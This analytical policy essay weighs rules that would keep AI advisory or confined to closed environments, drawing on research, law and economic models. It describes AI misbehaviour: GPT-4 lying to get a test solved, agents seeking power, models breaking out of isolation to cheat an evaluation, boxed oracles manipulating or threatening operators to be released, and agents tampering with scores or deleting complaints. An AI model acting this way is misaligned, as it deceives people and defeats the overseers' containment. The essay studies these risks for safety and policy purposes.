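Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals, and in return it might give them a cure for a type of cancer. Both sides would gain from each trade and could expect many more. Courts can enforce small exchanges, but a contract not to destroy each other would be useless because there might be nobody left to sue after a breach. If future trade raised each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 13, peace would be worth more than attacking a peaceful partner, which would yield 5.

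But mutual attack would still be stable. A side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful, no matter how much it could have gained from trade. The two sides would need some reason to trust each other before trade could protect them. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways, and consider giving AI systems legal duties once they have rights.

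Another objection is that people may eventually have nothing to sell that an AI would want to buy. Salib and Goldstein reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can inspect ten houses in an hour, or spend the hour on research worth $1,000. Each inspection costs it $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person $20 to do the job, even if the person is ten times slower.

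The principle shows that some trade can be worthwhile, but not that the gains will be large enough to keep the peace. If trade with people added only 1 to the AI's payoff, it would get 4 from peace and 5 from attacking. Cheap robots and computers could also reduce the $100 cost until it was no longer worth hiring a person at a wage they could live on.

The rights could also make an attack easier. An AI with property could buy computing power and hire people to act for it, and graded limits would withhold abilities like these. Trade might give the AI a reason not to use them against people, but a government that granted the rights would have to rely on that reason before anyone had found a way to check the AI's goals.

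## Whether advisory systems would stay advisory

A rule confining AI to advice would leave people to carry out every action, as Karnofsky wanted. Critics reply that the rule would be unstable because tools tend to turn into agents. They may mean that agents are more useful than advisory systems, that agents are more intelligent, or that an advisory system would become an agent without anyone intending it. Each claim could be true without the others, and they call for different responses. If agents are merely more useful, a law that binds every competitor might keep AI advisory. Restricting what companies sell would not solve the problem if advisory systems become agents unintentionally.

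### The cost of waiting for a person

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have a commercial advantage because people rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor who asks which share to buy wants the profit. An agent can deliver the result without waiting for a person.

The advantage of dropping human review grows as AI gets faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes. Suppose an AI system needs 30 minutes for a task and a person needs another 30 to check it. Dropping the check makes the work twice as fast. If a better model needs only three minutes, the check takes 30 of the 33 minutes, and dropping it makes the work 11 times as fast.

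The person may also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which players consult chess programs during a game. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

Some writers on AI risk predict that human-level agents will beat people who use AI tools in every important competition, including those for money and knowledge. For that to happen, agents must match people at whatever they still contribute, such as knowing what a client will accept. Agents must also be allowed to compete, and United Airlines, for one, has refused to allow it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt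 them to persist.

The pressure to turn advisory systems into agents is weaker where users need only information. The engineer Eric Drexler expects a future with many powerful but narrow AI services. Slate Star Codex's review of his *Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a superhuman Google Translate that would still only translate. Someone who just wants to understand a letter has no use for an agent that also replies to it.

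Developers have moved quickly to build agents where they are useful since Auto-GPT appeared in 2023. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some of the announcements made in 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". In July, two OpenAI researchers said they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Companies have an interest in promoting their products, but programmers' heavy use of agents by 2026 suggests the demand was real.

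### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns more if it can choose what to compute, what to observe and which examples to train on. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000°C. If it learns from measurements at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand to get within about one degree. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range every time, and ten measurements are enough.

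AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself and explored positions that were not in those records, which took it from professional level to well beyond any human.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best advisory system, because an agent can always choose to only give answers. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that it operates for long enough to make up for its losses while exploring. Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two equally intelligent, since it shows only that agents can match advisory systems.

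Most of the choices Gwern lists would be legal under an advice-only rule. For example, choosing which parts of a text to concentrate on or how long to keep computing has no effect outside the computer. AlphaGo learned by acting, but in a closed environment, and its owners could have used the trained program only to advise human players. A person could also take the ten temperature measurements at the system's request. The rule would do more damage where learning requires many real experiments in sequence. If a person took a day to approve each of 1,000 experiments, the series would last almost three years.

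Gwern's argument therefore supports letting AI systems act during training, but it does not show that they have to act in the world afterwards. Bengio's Scientist AI would be trained without rewards, so the argument is a more serious challenge to that design than to an ordinary chatbot with no tools.

### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead compared a large language model to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. He thinks a model can add intelligence to a person or an AI agent in the same way.

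The argument depends on how developers build these models. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge, fixed body of text. Barak estimated that this stage used 99.9% of the computing power behind a model like GPT-3.5. A light "adapter" of further training and instructions then turned the model into a chatbot, and a different adapter could turn the same model into an agent. He doubted that learning by acting could replace pretraining, because a model cannot take trillions of learning steps if it must wait for the result of an action at each one.

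Barak did not dispute Gwern's commercial argument. He wrote that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that he did not claim advisory systems could provide the same economic benefits. A commenter replied that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent, as Auto-GPT had shown, and that competition would encourage people to do it. Barak had already said much the same about how easy the conversion is. The disagreement is over where the intelligence comes from, and Barak's answer depends on pretraining remaining the main source.

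### What reinforcement learning added

Companies have since put much more effort into the adapter. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, which OpenAI scaled up a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning on tasks. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel, attributed major recent gains to this method. In February, Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* reported that Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, now worked mostly on reinforcement learning.

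Barak's 99.9% figure is out of date for at least one agent. Cursor states in *Introducing Composer 1.5*, published before March 2026, that training its coding model after pretraining took more computing power than the pretraining itself. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model.

However, spending on reinforcement learning is a poor measure of what a model learned, because it might just be an expensive way to improve the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, agrees that it is often cheaper to let a model think for longer about a problem it can already solve. But it adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of extra thinking would, and says there is little data on how these gains scale.

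Experiments on small models partly support Barak. Karan and Du reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025) that a better way of drawing answers from a pretrained model could match reinforcement learning on some reasoning tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 tries at each, the original model solved all 29, so it already had the ability but did not use it reliably.

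The result is less clear on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a small model on 120 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10% to 19%, while Karan and Du's method gave no consistent improvement over ordinary ways of sampling answers. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of positions but raised accuracy to 18%. The layer added by training was thin, as Barak's picture suggests, but the original model did much worse without it.

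Reinforcement learning can also produce abilities that seemed absent. *RL Grokking Recipe* (September 2025) describes a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 tries. After staged training, it solved all of them. Such results may be less common than gains in reliability. In the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (September 2025), about two-thirds of the studies of maths and programming mainly reported better accuracy on the first try, and about a third reported that the model could solve more problems when given many tries.

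Pretraining and reinforcement learning also make each other more effective, so it may be impossible to separate their contributions. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models to play chess. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total, reaching 32% for one of the models. But models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before, although it also reinforced some wrong moves.

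Most of these experiments concern maths and puzzles, where a model only has to give an answer. Qin, Huang and colleagues tested agency more directly in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (October 2026). They connected pretrained models to software that ran the models' commands, and asked them to fix 500 problems in real software projects. Each model began with three steps from another model's attempt and received a hint if it gave up too early or kept repeating itself. The best model fixed 39% of the problems on an average attempt.

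Two of the models also had versions with further training:

| Model | Pretrained only | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 49% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 38% | 74% |

The two versions ran on different software, so the training may not explain the whole difference. But the pretrained models succeeded at least half as often as the finished ones, which is more than a critic of Barak might expect. They were also erratic. In eight attempts at each problem, the pretrained MiMo fixed 59% of the problems at least once but only 16% every time. Someone using an advisory system can ask for several suggestions and choose the best, whereas an agent working alone usually has to succeed the first time. Further training may therefore help agents more than advisers, even where it adds little new ability.

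Qin and colleagues also found that models can acquire agency during pretraining. One of their models fixed 10% of the problems before its training data included records of agents at work, and 27% by the end of the next stage, which added such records and longer texts. Barak could count these records as part of the forklift because they are static data, but they teach a model how to act.

Overall, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both Barak's view that pretraining is important and Gwern's view that learning from the results of actions is valuable. Barak's adapter has become too large and useful to treat as a minor addition. But the experiments ran on computers set aside for training or testing, so they do not show that an AI system needs access to real accounts or machines to become intelligent.

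### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if an advisory system is very capable, the best plan it can find for reaching a goal may be to put the system itself in charge. The plan has to use the resources its owner has, and the system is one of them.

For example, a hospital director might ask the system how to cut waiting times. The system could suggest new rules for booking appointments, or that the hospital let it manage the bookings directly. If it would respond to cancellations faster than the staff, an honest comparison would favour giving it control. Armstrong adds that the plan might give the system control less openly, as a side effect of something complicated, or by getting people to consult it often and always follow its advice.

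This argument requires a system that searches through plans, counts itself among the available resources and would do the job better as an agent. A system that only estimates whether a scan shows a tumour does not meet these conditions. The argument also requires people to adopt the plan. The hospital's director could ask only for plans that the staff would carry out, or could read the recommendation and reject it. One commenter objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do that. Another replied that the suggested plan could still turn the tool into an agent.

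Armstrong also thinks the system might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. But it would have a reason to hide something only if it cared whether people carried out the plan. A system that merely reports the highest-scoring plan has no such reason, and Scientist AI is meant to have no preference about whether people carry out a plan.

There is little direct evidence that advisory systems recommend giving themselves more control. In January 2026, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and new businesses in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. Options involving AI appeared in 75% of the lists of recommendations and usually came first. This tendency to recommend AI as a field may simply reflect what people were writing about. It does not mean that a model favours giving control to itself.

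Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested for power-seeking in models that were already agents. In July 2026, they had leading models manage a simulated computer system and watched for behaviour such as acquiring resources or increasing their own autonomy beyond what the task required. After correcting for errors in the automated scoring, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5%. These rates are low, but even 1% could matter for a system that handles thousands of tasks. The study does not show what a more capable model would do, or what a model would recommend if it could not act.

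*Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. It gives the example of GPT-4, which told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve an anti-robot test for it. GPT-4 was already trying to complete a task, so the incident shows a model choosing dishonest means rather than an adviser starting to act. For now, an advisory system is more likely to become an agent because someone connects it to tools, or because its users stop checking its advice, than because of its training.

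### What a regulator could do with the layer

If Barak is right, agency is easy to add to a model, and a company other than the one that trained the model can add it. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding agent built on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor continued the pretraining and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. A rule that allowed Moonshot to publish a model only for giving advice would do little unless it also applied to companies like Cursor. Barak expected the same model to serve many agents with competing goals, in which case a regulator would have many operators to supervise.

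But because the software that carries out a pretrained model's commands is separate from the model, a government could restrict that software, or the access that banks, airlines and other businesses give to models, without restricting the models themselves. Such a rule would preserve most of a model's value as an adviser. Regulators would not need to settle where the model's intelligence came from, and the rule would still apply if developers mixed records of agents into the pretraining data.

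The growth of reinforcement learning gives regulators another option, which is to require approval for large training runs that use it. Connecting a published model to a browser is cheap, but training a first-rate agent may now take as much computing power as pretraining, which only some companies can afford. But the same method improves models that only answer questions, so the rule would also slow progress in advisory systems. And once a developer published a model trained this way, others could turn it into an agent without repeating the expensive training.

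## Whether closed environments can be kept apart from the world

Regulators could let developers give AI systems as much autonomy as they like inside games, simulations and laboratories, and restrict it only in open deployment. This rule would still allow much of the training that makes models more capable, such as AlphaGo's games against itself. But it would work only if the environments stayed closed, which is harder to ensure for a general-purpose model than for a program that plays Go.

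### Three tests of closure

An environment is closed if the system inside has few actions available to it, if little information gets out, and if nothing outside could help the system reach its goal. Information matters because people outside may act on what they read. The third condition is the easiest to overlook. When it holds, the system has no reason to look for a way out, or to use one that somebody leaves open.

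| Environment | Possible actions | What gets out | Could anything outside help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Legal moves | Moves and a result | Not if the goal is to win by the rules |
| Proof checker | Submitting proofs in a formal language | Proofs, which can be long, and a verdict | More computers would speed up the search |
| Simulator | Anything the simulator models | Plans, recordings and the trained system | More computers, or a way to change the score |
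| Isolated computer | Anything the computer can run | Whatever people read or copy | Often, depending on the task |

The outside world can affect a system that searches for mathematical proofs, even though no event can make an invalid proof valid. The system would find proofs sooner with more computers, and a bug in the proof checker, the software that verifies each step, could let a false proof pass. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in mathematical tools to manipulate its user.

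The same environment can be closed for one system and not for another. A Go program represents only the board, but a general-purpose model playing Go might work out that its score is a number in a file and that changing the number would count as winning. Even a harmless-sounding goal can give a system a reason to influence the world. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for the long-term accuracy of its predictions could benefit from making the world more predictable.

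### Oracles with hidden or limited answers

Armstrong, who argued that tools may plan to put themselves in charge, has also worked on ways to remove their reason for doing so. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. It assumes the worst case, in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. If people switched the oracle off before reading each answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also have no reason to give a useful answer.

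Their "counterfactual oracle" avoids this problem by leaving some answers unread. Usually, the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally and at random, software hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's forecast, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expected value. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by persuading a reader.

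Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 10 would therefore earn 13 if the oracle published a forecast of 10. For that company, a published forecast of 17.5 would come exactly true, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to inflate them. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because it predicts what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

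That is a drawback for an investor who wants to know what will actually happen, but an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because they helped prevent the danger.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", picks its answer from a short list that people believe is safe, perhaps only yes or no. Suppose people trust any five-bit message, which selects one of 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but nobody has checked all 1,024 combinations for safety. If people cannot grade the first half before they see the second, both oracles could gain by composing a message that gets them released.

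These arguments assume a simplified oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question. They also assume that only the answer leaves the box and, for the counterfactual design, that nobody can manipulate the scoring software. If an answer stays hidden, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then forecast a world influenced by the second one's answer. The counterfactual oracle can be rewarded only for things that somebody measures, so to find out whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test it even when they could not see the oracle's answer.

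### A goal that ends when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can take on a wider range of tasks because the operator judges its work. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the session before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn nothing. Because the agent maximises only the current session's reward, power over the outside world is useless to it.

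However, the agent has to learn this from experience. It might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and trick the operator into starting a process that later alters the number. If nobody has tampered with the computer's memory, both theories fit the agent's past equally well. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict events during a session. A theory in which outside events affect the reward has to represent the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

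They proved that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over and chooses its actions. This assumes that the agent considers the true explanation of the world and of the mentor's behaviour possible from the start. They also proved that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually settle for good on theories in which influencing the outside world does not affect its reward. This safety result further assumes that dangerous theories do need more memory and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

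Neither proof gives a date by which this happens. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. They observed that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better game-playing programs on a public leaderboard. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The work is still a useful counterexample to the idea that every capable agent would seek power, and it identifies what a practical version would have to imitate.

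### People act on the output

The operator eventually leaves the room with an answer that people may use. Cohen and colleagues concede that their agent has an incentive to be convincing, but an incentive to be correct only insofar as the operator can recognise a correct answer. They do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover a faulty solution, learn from it and ask the agent to argue against its next proposal. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof but less reassuring for the design of a bridge, where people might discover the fault only when the bridge collapses. An agent with no interest in the outside world would not seek such a collapse, but it would also have no interest in preventing one.

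The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could act only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But the operator would then have to give up any useful advice the agent had provided.

Shorter answers are easier to check but often less useful. A drug company that wants a new molecule needs more than a yes or no. A rule could require people to test the molecule before giving it to patients, as they would with one a chemist suggested, but then much of the protection would come from the testing rather than the closed environment.

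### From the simulator to the world

Developers often train a system in a closed environment in order to use it outside that environment. A driving simulator, for example, is more useful the more closely it resembles real roads. Training in the simulator protects other road users only until the developer puts the trained system in a car. A model that has learned to run a simulated company may also have skills that work in a real one.

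A model may also leave the closed environment with an unintended goal. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and safety tests but different behaviour in use. Suppose an agent in a simulated shop loses points for every recorded complaint. It might learn to satisfy customers or to keep the number of recorded complaints low. If the simulator has no way to delete a complaint, both goals could produce the same behaviour. The developer might see the difference only after giving the agent access to a real shop's database, where it can delete complaints.

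The theoretical designs do not solve this problem, because their safety depends on how people use the system. If a company copied Cohen's agent out of the sealed room and gave it an email account, the agent could affect the outside world before its session ended, and the proof would no longer apply. A regulator that allowed free experimentation in simulators would therefore need to treat the move to real accounts or machines as a separate decision, with its own limits on what the agent may do.

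### When the isolation breaks

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did so to cheat on an evaluation. The environment seems to have failed the test about goals as well as the one about actions, because the models were pursuing an evaluation result that something outside the environment could improve.

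Testers could choose tasks for which nothing outside the test environment is useful, but regulators also want to know how well models can hack or do research, and outside resources help with both. Those tests need isolation that holds even when the model has a reason to break it. Cohen and colleagues would use a computer with no outside connection and a mathematically verified operating system, in a room built to block every known way for information to escape. A company could come close to this for its most dangerous tests, but the setup would be slow, expensive and unsuitable for testing how an agent behaves on the live internet.

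One breach makes it hard to defend a rule that treats all testing as harmless because it happens before release, though it does not mean that every isolated computer will fail. A rule could instead allow a capable agent to be tested only if the isolation is strong enough, with stricter requirements for models that are better at finding weaknesses in software.

### The line in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Other EU law still applies to this work, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the Act, add that a system resulting from exempt research must comply once a company sells it or puts it to use.

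Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, interprets the exemption as covering experiments, pretraining and later training until the system is first deployed, even if only inside the company that built it. It is less certain how the Act treats general-purpose models that a company uses only internally.

The EU AI Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". Under Article 60, a company that wants to test a high-risk system this way must send a plan to a national authority and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must be told that they can withdraw at any time and how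 to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, according to the copy of Article 61 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended these testing rules to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated products. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Member states must have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running by August 2027, alone or jointly. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme for developing AI, and it can include tests in real-world conditions.

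The Act deals fairly well with a system that moves from the simulator to the world, because selling it or putting it into service ends the exemption. It is weaker when a system escapes during a test. A test on an isolated computer would seem to be exempt, and an escape would not obviously turn it into real-world testing, since the company never planned to use the system outside. Laws against hacking could still apply, but only after the damage had been done.

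California may intervene earlier in a model's development. In December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a bill that would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill would also let the state order a company to suspend a model's training, which would come closer to the safety check before training that Bengio proposed to the UN Security Council.

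## What restrictions on autonomy would cost the economy

A government that restricts autonomous AI gives up some output, partly because people must spend hours on approvals and do bargaining that agents could do for them. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma estimated the total loss by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents do any job at least as well as a person and can multiply. Sytsma treats these as extremes and does not predict either.

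### Two equations for output

In Tool World, a year's output depends on capital, technology and human workers:

Y = Kᵃ × (A × L)¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. Sytsma sets a at 0.35, a standard value, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%. AI affects output only by helping human researchers improve A.

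In Agent World, AI agents also join the workforce:

Y = Kᵃ × (A × (L + w × L_AI))¹⁻ᵃ

L_AI is the number of agents, and w is the number of human workers each agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. If a country with 100 million workers adds 100 million agents that are each as productive as a person, the labour term doubles and output rises by 57%, even if capital and technology stay the same.

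The population grows slowly, by about 0.7% a year in the United States in 2025, but a company can add agents by buying more computers. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing falls by 15% a year, to about 4% of its 2025 level by 2045. Sytsma also assumes that, starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can help create more agents. From then on, each fall in price also increases the number of agents a given amount of hardware supports.

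A third equation describes research:

Technology added in a year = λ × R × A⁰·⁴⁵

R is the effective number of researchers, and λ is a constant set so that technology grows by 0.9% in the first year, close to its recent rate. The exponent is below 1 because ideas seem to get harder to find. As A rises, the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement.

In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research on their own, and each counts as 1 to 20 human researchers. The number of people therefore limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Sytsma acknowledges that this makes Agent World's advantage unsurprising, and the purpose of the exercise is to estimate how large it is.

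### The typical run and the average run

Sytsma simulated the two economies 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a range.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's, but the gap was much smaller in a typical run. Typical growth rates of 4.6% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World imply a ratio of about 1.65 after 20 years ((1.046 ÷ 1.02)²⁰). Even the mean growth rates imply a ratio of only about 2.1.

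The average is so high because in some runs Agent World's output was several orders of magnitude larger. A single run can have this effect. If 999 runs had a ratio of 1.65 and the last had a ratio of 1,900, the average would be 3.55. In a typical run, keeping AI as an assistant makes the 2045 economy about 40% smaller than it could have been. That is still an enormous loss, but much less than the 72% implied by the headline figure.

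In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster, because Agent World had too little computing power and its agents were inefficient.

Three inputs explain most of the difference between runs: the number of agents that a unit of computing supports, the share of national income that goes into computing, and how productive an agent is at research. Sytsma labels the first and third "highly speculative" and says there is limited evidence for the second. The range for the first spans a factor of 1,000. Sytsma calls some other inputs "pure speculation", including the year in which agents start to multiply and a small adjustment to the exponent in the research equation, which allows for the possibility that agents make ideas easier or harder to find. Changing this adjustment by 0.01 can alter the growth gap by one to three percentage points a year. Running the model 1,000 times helps to explore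 these ranges, but it provides no evidence that they are right.

Sytsma also makes several assumptions that favour Agent World. The agents are safe and do what people want. They can replace human workers perfectly, and doing so causes no transition costs, such as long unemployment or a political backlash. The model has no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma states these assumptions and presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits, although he adds that growth could be faster still if AI changed how research works.

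Sytsma also simulated a stricter rule than most people propose. Tool World has no agents, whereas graded limits would allow many agents to work with little supervision, and Aguirre's scheme would let developers freely train a self-driving car. Either policy should cost less than the gap between Sytsma's two worlds, but he did not simulate anything in between.

### When agents do most of the research

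Sytsma concludes that partial adoption of AI agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits. In the Agent World runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, the economy grew only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, it grew much faster by 2045, although the report gives the difference as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year in different places. Sytsma's explanation is that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, and only a huge number of agents can overcome this.

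That would be a serious problem for graded limits, but part of the threshold comes from measuring agents as a share of all researchers. A country with two million human researchers would need about 220,000 equally productive AI researchers for agents to make up 10% of the total, two million for 50%, and 18 million for 90%. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies total research effort by 1.8, while going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by five, so the second step adds more growth, as expected.

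The runs with a high share of AI researchers also differ from the others in many ways. Computing tends to support many agents in these runs, and those agents also work in factories and offices. A government therefore can't use the result to predict what would happen if it capped the share at 50% and changed nothing else.

### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculated that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its lower output until 2045. The higher figure is for a planner who hardly minds risk. A very cautious planner needs less compensation because they give less weight to the few runs with very high growth. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times annual output.

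For the United States, 1.2 times annual output is about $32 trillion. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative is a risk of human extinction, even though the model leaves out most of the costs of agents.

A temporary ban would cost less than a permanent one. In the median run, having agents start to multiply one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output. A two-year delay would therefore cost roughly 1.2 times annual output, the same as the lower figure for staying in Tool World until 2045. This estimate is very uncertain, since the value of a year ranges from 20% to 380% of annual output even without the most extreme tenth of runs. The cost of proposals such as Bengio's 2023 ban on powerful systems "unless proven safe" would depend on how long the proof takes.

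### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Comparing these sums with a risk to human life requires putting a value on life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that became a journal article in 2024, Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a common American figure of about $10 million per life.

At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Reducing the chance that all of them die by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion, slightly more than Sytsma's lower figure. His higher figure, about $75 trillion, corresponds to a reduction of 2.2 points. On this rough calculation, keeping AI as an assistant until 2045 would be worth the cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 to 2.2 percentage points. The calculation leaves out people in other countries and future generations.

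Jones asks a related question, which is how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. His rule is to continue as long as

v(c) ≤ g ÷ δ

where g is the growth that the AI adds each year and δ is the chance each year that it causes extinction. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c). Here c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is how much they benefit from it, and u′(c) is how much they would benefit from a little more.

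Jones estimates v at about 6 for the United States, because people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. Suppose the AI adds 10% growth and carries a 1% risk each year. Then g ÷ δ is 10, which is more than 6, so people should use it. If the risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is only 5, and they should switch it off at once. With the 2.6 percentage points of extra growth in Sytsma's median run, the cut-off risk would be about 0.4% a year.

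When the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should stop once they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption benefits people equally, however rich they already are, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance that everyone had died. Jones prefers to assume a limit to how much anyone can benefit from consumption. In one version with such a limit, people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

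Jones's second model treats the danger as a one-time risk of extinction that people take when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept for different values of γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1.01, each doubling of consumption adds almost as much benefit as the last, while at 2 or 3 the total benefit has a limit, however much consumption grows.

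| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI gives everyone infinite consumption, with no change in the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

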